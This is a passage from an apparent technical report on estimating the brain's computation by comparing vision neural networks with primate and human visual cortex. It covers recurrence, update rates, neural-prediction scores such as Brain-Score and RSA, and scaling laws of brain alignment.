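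These experiments show that signals from outside the visual cortex affect IT's output, but they don't test the feedback connections between IT, V4 and V1. If a classifier does work that requires both IT and part of the prefrontal cortex in a monkey, it replaces a region larger than the visual cortex. Counting only visual neurons then makes the scaling factor S, and therefore the brain estimate, too high. Nobody knows by how much, and Wehrheim and Kar note that there is still no computational account of what the prefrontal area contributes.

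### Recurrent steps as extra layers

A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps computes the same thing as a deeper feedforward network whose layers share weights. Kar and colleagues, who take this equivalence from a 2016 paper by Liao and Poggio, suggest that the extra layers in very deep classifiers partly approximate what the brain does by reusing the same neurons.

Suppose an area has 1,000 units, each connected to every unit in the area, including itself. It has a million weights, and one update takes about 2 million FLOP. An engineer can run this area for five steps or replace it with five layers, each computed from the one before:

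| | One area, five steps | Five layers, shared weights | Five layers, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights to store | 1 million | 1 million | 5 million |
| Units, if each is a physical part | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Connections, if each is a physical part | 1 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| FLOP per image | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

Recurrence saves a brain a great deal of space and energy, because neurons and synapses are physical parts that need both. *Recurrent Connections in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream Mediate a Trade-Off* (Nayebi, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2023) likewise connects recurrence with a trade-off between how well a network recognises objects and how large it is. A graphics processor already uses the same arithmetic circuits for every layer, so recurrence saves it memory but no operations. A recurrent program could save operations by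 stopping early on easy images, but so could a feedforward program with an exit partway through.

A classifier's lack of recurrence is therefore a reason to raise an estimate only if the classifier does less computation per image than the brain's repeated steps require. If V1, V2, V4 and IT count as four equal stages, the two extra stages that Kar and colleagues infer for challenge images add 50% to the computation of a single pass. The increase is larger if every area keeps updating while the signals circulate. V1 becomes active at about 40 milliseconds and the answer is available in IT at 145, which leaves time for about ten updates of 10 milliseconds each. The four areas together would then do about ten times the computation of a single pass. A network such as ResNet-152, with 152 layers, may already include much of this extra computation.

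### Models of moving images

In ordinary vision, the input also changes while the brain is still processing what came before. *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks* notes that people can detect a target picture in a stream that shows each picture for only 13 milliseconds. Standard models don't explain this ability well.

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, tested 47 networks, some trained on video and others on still images, against fMRI recordings of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second clips. They used regression to predict the recorded activity from each network's features, and also checked whether clips that produced similar responses in a network did so in the brain. By both measures, V-JEPA 2, a family of networks trained to predict hidden parts of videos, scored best across the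 visual cortex. But several networks trained on still images, including CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, scored about as well in most areas.

This near-tie provides little evidence about motion or timing. The researchers ran each image network on one frame at a time and averaged the results over the clip. That average would be the same if the frames ran backwards or in random order, so it can't represent the direction of motion. The fMRI data also had only one response per voxel for each clip. A network can therefore do well in this comparison without tracking any changes within a three-second clip.

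Recordings from mice allow a better test because they follow individual neurons during a film. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built a model of the mouse visual cortex that predicts each neuron's activity over time. Its first part uses eye position to calculate what the mouse sees on the screen. A second part takes in the mouse's running and pupil size, which affect activity in the visual cortex. The core, which does most of the computation, combines filters that span several frames with a recurrent component called a long short-term memory, which carries values from one frame to the next. Finally, the model takes a weighted sum of the core's features at each neuron's receptive field.

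The researchers trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. To model a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the other parts. With less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse, these models reached a correlation that was 65% of the noise ceiling. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of data to match this. The shared core also improved predictions for kinds of stimulus absent from the training data, including moving dots and still photographs.

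Wang and colleagues applied the model to MICrONS, a project that recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the anatomy of the same tissue. In its 14 recording sessions, median scores were 0.48 to 0.65 for models trained from scratch and 0.58 to 0.76 for models with the shared core. Squaring these scores shows that the models with the shared core explained about 34% to 58% of the explainable variance. Much of the neurons' response to the film remained unexplained, even though the models had information about the animal's movements.

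Replacing the multi-frame filters with single-frame ones lowered the score by only 0.88%. The recurrent component could still carry information from earlier frames, so the small drop doesn't show that time hardly matters in the mouse visual cortex. The recordings track calcium, which rises when a neuron fires and takes much longer than a spike to fade. A high score is therefore evidence that the model follows the neurons' activity over fractions of a second, but not that its timing is accurate to the millisecond.

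### The cost of more frequent updates

An estimator who wants a machine to process video has to decide how often it should update. ResNet-152, which Carlsmith puts at about 1e10 FLOP per image, gives a simple example. Suppose its input is 224 pixels wide and covers the central 10 degrees of the visual field. The image of someone walking past five metres away then moves about 360 pixels a second. The table shows the computation at three update rates and how far the walker's image moves between updates:

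| Updates per second | Time between updates | FLOP/s | Movement between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 ms | 1e11 | 36 pixels |
| 50 | 20 ms | 5e11 | 7 pixels |
| 1,000 | 1 ms | 1e13 | 0.4 pixels |

The network and its accuracy on photographs are the same in each row, but the last figure is 100 times the first. Ten updates a second seem to be enough for naming objects because, according to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, the eyes provide only four or five new views a second in natural viewing. Following a moving object takes more updates, and 50 a second is about the frame rate of smooth video. A thousand a second make sense only if the match criterion includes spike timing to the millisecond, as it did for the recurrent retinal model, which used 0.83-millisecond steps.

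A required response time can also raise the figure. If a machine must name each new view within 20 milliseconds but gets only five views a second, it needs 5e11 FLOP/s while processing a view but averages 5e10 FLOP/s. The peak is the relevant figure for a machine that does nothing else, though the average may be more appropriate in a larger system that can use the processor for other tasks between views.

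Much of the computation at 1,000 updates a second is redundant, because most of the picture barely changes in a millisecond. A program could keep the previous results and recompute only the units whose inputs have changed noticeably. Suppose five eye movements a second each require a full pass, and 2% of the computation needs repeating every millisecond. The full passes take 5e10 FLOP/s and the partial updates 2e11, for a total of 2.5e11 instead of 1e13. The program would also have to check for changes, but comparing a value with the previous one takes about one operation, while recomputing a unit can take thousands. Small ignored changes could add up, so the program would occasionally need to run a full pass.

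The savings are smaller when the camera moves continuously, because nearly every pixel changes. They may also be smaller in a recurrent network, where the units can keep updating after the picture stops changing, as IT's activity does. Those updates are new steps in the computation, so skipping them could change the network's output.

An estimate that already counts an update of every area each 10 milliseconds should not include a separate factor for recurrence. Those 100 updates a second take ten times the computation of processing ten images a second with one pass each. This is the same tenfold increase as in the recurrent example with four visual areas, where each area updated ten times before IT had the answer. Multiplying by ten for recurrence and again for the update rate would count the same operations twice and make the brain estimate ten times too high.

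## Predicting neural responses as the test of a match

Neuroscientists usually compare a network with the visual cortex by testing how well the network's internal activity predicts the responses of real neurons. An estimator could use this test instead of task accuracy to decide whether the two match. A network would then count as doing V1's job if it predicted the responses of V1 neurons about as well as the noise in those responses allows.

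### From images to a prediction score

An experimenter shows an animal a large set of images, repeats at least some of them, and records each neuron's spike counts. A researcher then runs the same images through a network and records the activity of every unit in one layer. Nobody knows in advance which units correspond to which neurons, so the researcher fits a linear map, which predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the units' activity:

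predicted response = b + w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + ...

Here a1, a2 and so on are the units' activities for one image. The researcher fits the constant b and the weights w1, w2 and so on to best reproduce the neuron's responses to most of the images, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher usually repeats this for several layers and keeps the layer that predicts best.

The score comes from images that played no part in the fitting. The researcher correlates the predicted responses with the recorded ones and then corrects for noise. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) uses a calculation that amounts to:

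share of explainable variance = ( r / √(R_neuron × R_model) )²

R_neuron is the reliability of the neuron's responses, which is the square of the noise ceiling defined earlier. R_model is the reliability of the predictions. A typical network gives the same response to an image every time, but the weights are fitted to noisy recordings, so fitting them to a second recording would give slightly different predictions.

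For example, if a neuron has b = 2 and weights of 3 and −1 on two units, an image that gives those units activities of 4 and 2 leads to a prediction of 2 + 12 − 2 = 12 spikes a second. If the predictions for four test images are 12, 5, 8 and 3, and the neuron's averaged responses are 10, 7, 9 and 2, the correlation is 0.88 and its square is 0.78. If R_neuron is 0.9 and R_model is 1, the model explains 0.78/0.9, or 87%, of the explainable variance. If R_model is 0.95 instead, it explains 92%. Real studies use far more test images and report the average or median over many neurons.

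### Brain-Score and representational similarity

Brain-Score is a public platform for scoring networks this way. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes an early version, which fits the map on 90% of the images, tests it on the other 10%, and does this ten times with different test images. The score for each brain area is the median correlation across its neurons. The overall score is the average of the V4 score, the IT score, the network's agreement with people's choices of object, and how well the network reproduces when IT's activity reveals the object's category.

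An average like this can't serve as the coverage fraction, because a network that scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 has the same overall score, 0.4, as one that scores 0.4 on everything. Prince and colleagues also object that Brain-Score accepts any layer of any network as the match for an area. The best match for V1 might be a layer halfway through one network, and the best match for V4 an earlier layer of another. Someone estimating compute would then not know which layers' FLOP to count.

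Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with the brain without fitting a map between them. It measures how different the responses to each pair of images are, once in the brain and once in the network, and correlates the two lists of differences. Suppose the differences in IT are 0.2 between a dog and a wolf, 0.9 between the dog and a car, and 0.8 between the wolf and the car. If the network's differences are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, the two lists correlate at 0.99, even though the network's numbers are lower.

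RSA compares whole populations, so it ignores how information is divided among neurons. For example, one system might have a neuron that responds only to faces and another that responds only to houses, while a second system has two units that each respond to a mixture of the two. The difference between the responses to a face and a house could be the same in both systems, and a linear map could recover the original neurons' responses from the mixtures. RSA and linear prediction would then both give a perfect match, although only the first system contains a face neuron.

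### The first results from monkeys

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) showed that a network designed to recognise objects could predict the responses of neurons when only a linear map was fitted to the neural data. The network's top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, and an intermediate layer explained 51.7% in V4. The order of the layers matched the order of the areas, although nobody had built that match into the network.

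Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, tested the same approach on V1. Two monkeys kept their eyes on a point while they were shown 1,450 photographs and four sets of textures made from them, for 60 milliseconds each. The researchers counted spikes from 40 to 100 milliseconds after each image appeared. They kept the 166 of 262 neurons in which the image accounted for at least 15% of the variance in the spike count.

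The researchers used VGG-19, a classifier with 16 convolutional layers trained on ImageNet. Its first layer explained 31% of the explainable variance and its fifth layer 51.6%, and the score fell steadily in later layers. Which layer predicts best depends partly on the size of the input image, because this determines how much of the scene each unit covers. The researchers also tried larger and smaller images, but the fifth layer at the original size still gave the best result.

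They also trained a three-layer network from scratch on the V1 recordings and fitted two older kinds of model:

| Model | Explainable variance explained in V1 |
|---|---|
| Linear-nonlinear model | 16.3% |
| Hand-designed edge filters | 45.6% |
| Three-layer network trained on the neurons | 49.8% |
| Fifth layer of the classifier | 51.6% |

The classifier scored only 6 percentage points higher than a bank of edge filters based on decades-old theories of V1, even though the two models compute very different things. Both failed to predict about half of the variation in V1's responses that the image determines. These results make it hard to use the score to measure how much of V1's job a machine does.

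### Scores since 2019

Later scores are hard to rank because they depend on the recordings and on the correction for noise. According to Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, networks that predict IT well explain about 50% of the variance, close to the figure from 2014. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT, which correspond to 90% and 77% of the variance when squared. The V4 figure has a standard deviation of 0.30, so some individual values probably exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. This suggests that the noise was poorly estimated in those cases.

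Feather and colleagues report that the best networks reach about 90% of the consistency between animals in a common IT benchmark. A network can do this while explaining only half of the variance. For example, if a network's corrected correlation with one monkey's neurons is 0.70 and a second monkey's is 0.78, the network reaches 90% of the second monkey's correlation but explains 49% of the explainable variance.

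### The case for neural prediction

The main attraction of this criterion is that researchers don't have to list the region's tasks first. IT's activity carries an object's position, size and pose as well as its category, so a network that kept only the category would predict that activity badly, even if researchers had never thought of testing for position. Task accuracy, in contrast, measures performance only on the tasks in the benchmark.

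This advantage is limited because the noise ceiling usually treats activity caused by running, reward or expectation as noise. Neural prediction therefore covers only the information that neurons carry about the images in the experiment, however the brain uses it.

A prediction test can also expose a network that gets the right answers differently from the brain region, such as by recognising cows from the grass behind them. Such a network could fail to predict recordings made while an animal looks at cows on beaches. A good match to the neurons also strengthens the case for scaling up from the region to the whole brain.

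But the criterion can be too strict for estimating computing power. Feather and colleagues note that researchers generally don't consider a model brain-like if it performs tasks better than people. Someone making an estimate has no reason to reject a machine for outperforming people, as long as it can do everything the region does.

### How much the linear map contributes

In the VGG-19 model, each neuron's map has 25,601 fitted numbers, more than three times the number of images. A map with so many fitted numbers can fit the noise in the recordings. Cadena and colleagues limited this with penalties that favoured maps using few units close together in the image. Without the penalties, the score fell from 52% to 33%. This change in the fitting method affected the score about three times as much as replacing the edge filters with the classifier did.

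Testing on new images prevents a map from scoring well by memorising noise, but the map can still rearrange the network's features into something the network itself never computes. The 2026 study *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* removed every unit that responded selectively to categories such as faces from a network layer before fitting the maps. It concluded that these units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting brain areas that prefer the same categories, so a map can evidently predict a face area's response from units with no preference for faces.

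One remedy is a stricter map. The strictest kind matches each neuron with a single unit, and a variant called soft matching does nearly the same for populations of different sizes. But even two healthy animals don't match neuron for neuron, so a very strict map could lead us to conclude that one monkey's IT doesn't do the same job as another's. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes a map that is flexible enough to predict one animal's responses from another's, but otherwise as specific as possible. This rule is sensible because a map that fails between two brains can't be a fair test of a network.

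### Networks that nobody has trained

A network with random weights also predicts neurons better than chance. Its random filters still respond to differences in brightness, and a linear map can combine thousands of their outputs into a useful prediction. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* uses such a network as a baseline. V1 and V4 both matched the same layer of the untrained network, whereas in most trained networks V4 matched a later layer than V1. So at least this ordering doesn't come from the architecture alone.

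Untrained networks are a serious problem for estimates of computation because training doesn't change the FLOP per image. If a network explains 30% of the variance before training and 50% afterwards, more than half of the final score doesn't come from what the network learned. Anyone making such an estimate should at least report the untrained score beside the trained one.

A better answer is to examine which parts of the response a model predicts. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings from eight people who each saw the same 515 photographs several times. The voxels in an area tend to vary together, so a few combined patterns, called dimensions, describe most of the response that recurs across viewings. In V1 to V4, three dimensions accounted for 89% of this recurring response on average, weighted by how reliably they recurred. The researchers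 measured how fully each model's predictions could reproduce these dimensions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then compared trained and untrained versions of the same networks in 29 cases where their prediction accuracy differed by no more than 0.01. In 23 of these, the two versions differed more in the dimensions they recovered than 90% of comparable pairs of human brains did. The trained version recovered more in 21 cases. All 29 pairs would have counted as ties under a standard prediction score. They tested only early and middle visual areas and didn't try to interpret the dimensions, so the method detects a mismatch but doesn't identify which function is missing.

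### Different networks with the same score

Trained networks also predict neural responses about as well as one another. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* found that all the architectures it tested predicted human visual areas equally well after training and fitting. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports that networks trained only on fMRI responses rival the best networks trained on visual tasks. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on fMRI responses from V1 to V4. When each area had its own branch of the network, good predictions did not require the later areas to build on the earlier ones.

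The ties might mean that the networks have found the same solution. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* looked for dimensions that recur across 162 vision models. Models with more of these shared dimensions predicted responses in monkey IT better, with a correlation of 0.74. On this view, networks with different designs learn some of the same features because they all learn from the same visual world, and brains learn those features too.

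The networks may also tie because the test is too easy and misses their differences. For someone estimating computing power, this matters more than the ties themselves. If several networks do the region's job, the estimator can use the one that needs the fewest FLOP/s, but if the test is too easy, that network may pass without doing the job.

There is good evidence that the usual measures miss real differences. Marvi and colleagues compared image-classifying networks with the three pathways of the human visual cortex and found that both linear prediction and RSA gave high scores for all three. The high score for the dorsal pathway, which guides movement, is suspicious because training on still photographs is unlikely to teach a network to do that pathway's work. They then applied a stricter measure, which divides the network's responses into 20 components, as they had done for the brain,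 and notes which component responds most to each image. It then checks whether pairs of images that share a strongest component in one system also share one in the other. Unlike RSA, this measure can detect whether the two systems divide information among their neurons in a similar way. By this measure, the networks matched the ventral pathway clearly and the other two much less well.

Höfling and colleagues devised another test based on a region's relationships with other regions. They measured how well each visual area in one person predicts every visual area in another. V1, for example, should predict the other person's V1 best and later areas less well, and a network that performs the same task as V1 should show the same pattern. The areas' patterns were similar from person to person, and for early areas they resembled a map of the physical connections between regions in 1,065 people.

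None of the 47 networks matched these patterns as well as another person's brain did. V-JEPA 2, the video network with the best ordinary scores, did especially badly. One of its layers predicted V1 and later areas about equally well, which suggests that the layer mixes simple and complex features. That makes the layer a poor model of V1 alone, but it is weaker evidence that the network lacks anything V1 computes, because a layer that also predicts later areas may contain V1's information plus more.

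### Units that the brain does not predict

Extra features of this kind don't lower an ordinary prediction score, since the linear map can give them zero weight. Muzellec and Kar therefore did the reverse, using the recorded IT neurons to predict each unit in the network. Suppose a layer has 100 units, 50 of which copy IT's signals exactly while the rest compute something unrelated. The layer would predict IT perfectly, but the IT neurons would predict only the 50 copied units.

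York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a difference of this sort in real networks. The experiment used 1,320 images, plus 300 outlines, drawings and other artistic versions. Many units in networks with good ordinary scores could not be predicted from IT. Between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions. This comparison is an important control because the electrodes record only a tiny part of IT, and a sample too poor to predict a network's units would also do badly at predicting another monkey's neurons.

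The units that IT could predict were also more closely related to people's behaviour in recognising objects. The unpredictable ones may be useless to an estimator, or they may do something that the brain does outside IT. If they are useless, removing them would reduce the FLOP/s. For instance, keeping only a fifth of the units in each of two neighbouring layers would leave a twenty-fifth of the connections between them. But a unit with no counterpart in IT might still feed into one that has a counterpart, so an engineer would have to check that the remaining units still worked.

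### Images outside the test set

A prediction score applies to the kinds of image used in the experiment. In V1, Cadena and colleagues found that models fitted only to responses to textures predicted responses to photographs about as well as models fitted to the photographs, even when the textures looked almost like noise. This is encouraging, but every image was a still, grey patch covering 2 degrees of the visual field, so the result provides little evidence about colour, motion or the wider scene.

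A model may also predict well because of something incidental in the images. Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2024 that networks predict IT disproportionately by processing image backgrounds. Feather and colleagues reply that IT carries information about more than the object's category, so predicting the effect of the background is part of predicting IT. This reply is convincing only to the extent that the background affects IT and the network in the same way. Comparing the network with another monkey's IT would help to establish this.

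Choosing images on which models disagree makes the test harder. The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* summarises a review by Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that recommends this. Two networks might predict nearly the same response to every ordinary photograph of a dog. A researcher can find or generate a picture for which one predicts 5 spikes and the other 50, then show it to an animal. The animal's response to that picture can provide more evidence about which network predicts better than its responses to a thousand pictures on which they agree.

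### Prediction and use

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers et al., 2023) argues more broadly that the standard image sets don't test which features produce the good predictions, so a network can score well while having little in common with human vision. The paper calls for controlled experiments that change one feature at a time, and reports that networks fail to reproduce most findings from such experiments in psychology. Two equally good predictions can also imply quite different effects of damage, as the earlier experiment with AlexNet and the fusiform face area showed.

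Defenders of these networks can point to experiments in which the model has to predict the result of an intervention. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to generate images that should drive chosen sites in monkey V4 as strongly as possible. Many of the images produced activity above the level seen with ordinary photographs. This is a harder test than predicting responses to held-out photographs, because the images look unlike anything in the original set. But the experiment still changes only the input, so it doesn't show what the rest of the brain does with V4's activity.

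Electrical stimulation tests that more directly. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) used networks whose units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex, where neighbouring units respond similarly. They recorded from IT in two macaques while the animals viewed 4,000 images, and found the position on the sheet where a simulated grid of 64 electrodes best matched the real one. This gave each electrode exactly one counterpart in the model, so no flexible map could make up for a mismatch.

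The monkeys saw a picture from a series of seven that changed gradually from one image to another, and chose which of those two images it resembled more. On some trials, the researchers passed a small current through one electrode. The model represented the current as extra activity that faded with distance from the electrode, and predicted how far the monkey's choices would shift. The predicted and actual shifts correlated at 0.53, though the model tended to overestimate their size.

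This is the best evidence here that a network can capture both IT's activity and how the brain uses it. The evidence is still modest, because a correlation of 0.53 accounts for 28% of the variation in the shifts. In a second experiment, stimulation moved one monkey's choices in the intended direction (p = 0.043), but the researchers couldn't repeat the experiment in the other monkey because its electrode signals had deteriorated.

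### Another brain as the standard

None of these measures has an obvious passing score. In their NeuroAI Turing Test, Feather and colleagues set one by comparing brains with each other. The researcher chooses a measure and calculates the distance between every pair of animals, then between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

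This gives the criterion a definite endpoint, and the results show that models come closer to it in some brain areas than in others. Besides the 90% figure for monkey IT, Feather and colleagues report similar results for human fMRI and for the mouse visual cortex. In a frontal area of the monkey brain, however, the best models fall far short of the consistency between animals. They conclude that researchers need new benchmarks for object recognition more than slightly better scores on the old ones.

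The statistical part of the test is weak when there are few animals. Three monkeys give three monkey-to-monkey distances to compare with the model's three distances to the monkeys. With three values in each group, the usual two-sided rank test can't give a p-value below 0.1, so every model passes that part at the normal threshold of 0.05. A better version would require the researcher to show that the model's distances exceed those between monkeys by no more than a stated amount.

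A single other brain may also be too low a standard. A linear map can use many thousands of noiseless units from a network, but perhaps only a few hundred noisy recording sites from another animal. Höfling and colleagues found that the best networks equalled or beat individual human brains at linear prediction in almost all visual areas, though not by RSA. When they averaged several people's recordings to reduce the noise, the human standard was substantially higher. The averaged standard is preferable because poor recordings don't make the region's task easier.

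### The computation needed to predict V1

The V1 results give a rough idea of how this criterion affects a FLOP count. For the 40-by-40-pixel images that Cadena and colleagues gave their models, the first five layers of VGG-19 need about 3.6e8 FLOP. The three-layer network trained on the neurons has 23,936 weights that all the neurons share. Applying each of these weights at every pixel would take 7.7e7 FLOP, so the network needs at most about a fifth as much computation for nearly the same score. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* simplifies further, to two-layer models of V1 neurons in mice and monkeys.

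These counts leave out the linear map. A classifier only has to produce one label per image, but a machine that replaces V1 has to produce a signal for each neuron that sends its output elsewhere. The VGG-19 map takes about 51,000 FLOP per neuron per image. At ten images a second, that comes to 1.4e14 FLOP/s for the 280 million neurons in one estimate of human V1. On average, 20 of the layer's 256 sets of features accounted for 82% of the map's total strength. Keeping only those 20 would reduce the figure to about 1.1e13 FLOP/s, probably with some loss of accuracy.

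The true requirement could be lower, because many V1 neurons signal only to other V1 neurons, which a replacement wouldn't have to reproduce, and because neighbouring neurons could share parts of their maps. The smaller figure is about 1,000 times what EfficientNet-B2 needs to classify ten photographs a second, and nearly all of the difference comes from requiring an output for every neuron instead of one label. That much computation would account for only about half of the explainable variance, and nobody knows how much more the other half would take.

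## How model size relates to task accuracy and to neural prediction

In V1, a small network trained on the recordings predicted neural responses about as well as a classifier that needs at least five times as much computation. If other visual areas are similar, a larger classifier would label more photographs correctly without predicting neural responses any better, so the two match criteria, task accuracy and neural prediction, would require machines of different sizes.

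### The early link between accuracy and prediction

For several years, task accuracy and neural prediction seemed to improve together. Yamins and colleagues suggested in 2014 that networks would predict neural responses better as they got better at recognising objects. In *Brain-Score* (2018), Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues tested this on dozens of well-known classifiers and a set of small, randomly assembled networks. Among the small networks, ImageNet accuracy correlated with the overall Brain-Score at 0.92. Among classifiers with a top-1 accuracy of 70% or more, the correlation was not statistically significant.

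Some of this weakening is expected statistically, because noise can hide a trend over a narrow range even when the trend is obvious over a wide one. The accurate classifiers ranged only from about 70% to 83% in accuracy and from roughly 0.52 to 0.56 in Brain-Score, and the neural part of the score came from just 88 neurons in V4 and 168 in IT.

But PNASNet, the most accurate classifier in the comparison, matched people's pattern of errors considerably worse than the older ResNet-101 did. CORnet-S, a recurrent network, had one of the three highest overall scores even though, according to *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, it has far fewer layers than most of its competitors.

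### Six hundred networks trained for comparison

Published networks differ in design, training images and training time, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. For *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) therefore trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. They used standard designs, including ResNets, EfficientNets and vision transformers (networks that cut an image into patches and process each patch using information from all the others). They varied the width of one ResNet from one-sixteenth to four times the original, and the training set from one photograph per category to the full collection.

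They scored every network on monkey recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and called the average its neural alignment. They also measured behavioural alignment, which is how closely a network's confusions between objects match those of primates. Both scores are noise-corrected correlations, with a maximum of 1. The fitted curves are:

neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

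Here C is the total computation used in training, in units of 1e13 FLOP. The curves give these values:

| FLOP used in training | Neural alignment | Behavioural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1e17 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 1e19 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 1e21 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 1e23 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

If the curves hold that far, which Gokce and Schrimpf don't claim, increasing training compute from ResNet-152's (about 1e19 FLOP) to CoAtNet-7's (about 2e23 FLOP) would raise neural alignment by 0.05 and behavioural alignment by 0.27.

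Neural alignment levels off at 0.48. Behavioural alignment has no such limit, but it rises so slowly that a perfect score is out of practical reach. Halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much training, and a score of 0.9 would take about 1e32 FLOP. Behavioural alignment rose closely with ImageNet accuracy, whereas neural alignment rose with it at first and then flattened.

These curves describe training compute, while the functional method needs the compute used to run the finished network, which grows at a different rate. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that alignment improves most when the number of weights grows as C^0.3 and the number of training images seen grows as C^0.7, where C is training compute. A thousand times as much training compute would then mean about 8 times as many weights and 126 times as many images. If FLOP per image grow in proportion to the weights, the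 network would need only about 8 times as many FLOP/s to run. Alignment levelled off at 0.44 when they increased only the number of weights, and at 0.46 to 0.48 when they increased only the number of images.

Network design mattered most when training data were scarce. ResNets and EfficientNets predicted neural responses fairly well before any training, and CORnet-S did well after very little, while vision transformers needed many images to catch up. With enough training, all the designs predicted about equally well. This is stronger evidence of convergence than the similar result Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues reported earlier in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, because they tested nine networks on only 62 images.

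### What sets the plateau

A score that stops rising could mean that the networks lack something the brain computes, or that the experiment can't detect further improvement. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) repeated the analysis on eight datasets, three of monkey electrode recordings and five of human fMRI, EEG or MEG. Alignment levelled off in all of them. Networks not used to fit the curves, including the very large DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP, followed the same trend and had similar scores despite big differences in size and training data.

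However, the height of the plateau depended on the recordings, and scores kept improving when the researchers used more recorded responses to fit the linear map. The fitted curves eventually reach 1 for four of the human datasets, a little over 0.9 for a large set of recordings from monkey V1, V4 and IT, and about 0.8 for the largest fMRI dataset. These are extrapolations, but they suggest that a shortage of recordings explains a good part of the apparent limit. The 2024 plateau of 0.48 therefore does not prove that classifiers lack half of what the ventral pathway computes.

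The researchers also trained existing networks further on a mix of brain recordings and ordinary classification. A small vision transformer's average alignment with the recordings rose from 0.529 to 0.535, but its classification accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. A version with more than ten times as many weights started at 0.539 and rose to 0.547. Further training therefore raised the small network's alignment by more than half of the original gap between the two networks, without increasing the FLOPs per image.

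### Larger gains in the DINOv3 study

*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence* seems at first to contradict all this. In that study, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from photographs without labels, and found that larger versions were reliably more like the brain. They compared the networks with fMRI recordings from eight people, who each saw about 10,000 scenes, and with MEG recordings from four. The average correlations with the fMRI responses were:

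| Version | Weights | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Each version has roughly four times as many weights as the one before, but the gains shrink from 0.005 to 0.004 to 0.002, so the score seems to be approaching a plateau. The differences are statistically reliable because the researchers had a lot of data, but a 52-fold increase in size raised the score by only 11%. The full DINOv3, with 7 billion weights, had a final score of about 0.09 in a separate analysis, so there is no sign that going beyond the Giant version helped.

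The scores are low partly because the researchers didn't correct for noise and averaged over many parts of the cortex, including frontal areas that respond weakly to pictures. In the best voxel, the correlation was 0.45. Most of the benefit of model size was in those frontal areas, and V1 and V2 gained least. Gokce and Schrimpf found the same gradient within the visual system, where more training improved alignment with behaviour most, followed by alignment with IT, V4, V2 and V1. Both teams also found that the training images matter. Versions of DINOv3 trained on satellite pictures or microscope images of cells predicted brain activity less well than a version trained on the same number of everyday photographs.

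The fMRI recordings that Raugel and colleagues used are also among Gokce and colleagues' eight datasets. The two studies differ mainly in emphasis. Raugel and colleagues tested whether model size has any effect and found that it does, while Gokce and colleagues examined how much further increases in size would help and found that they would add very little.

An estimator who insisted on the best available prediction score would multiply the estimate of the brain's computing power by 52 to gain 0.01 in correlation. This assumes that a vision transformer splits an image into 196 patches and uses every weight once per patch, so the Small version needs about 8e9 FLOP per image and the Giant version 4e11.

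### Whether better classifiers are becoming worse models

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the most accurate networks predict brain activity less well than older ones. They report that the best scores for predicting Brain-Score's IT recordings peaked at about half of the variance explained, when networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, and have fallen since.

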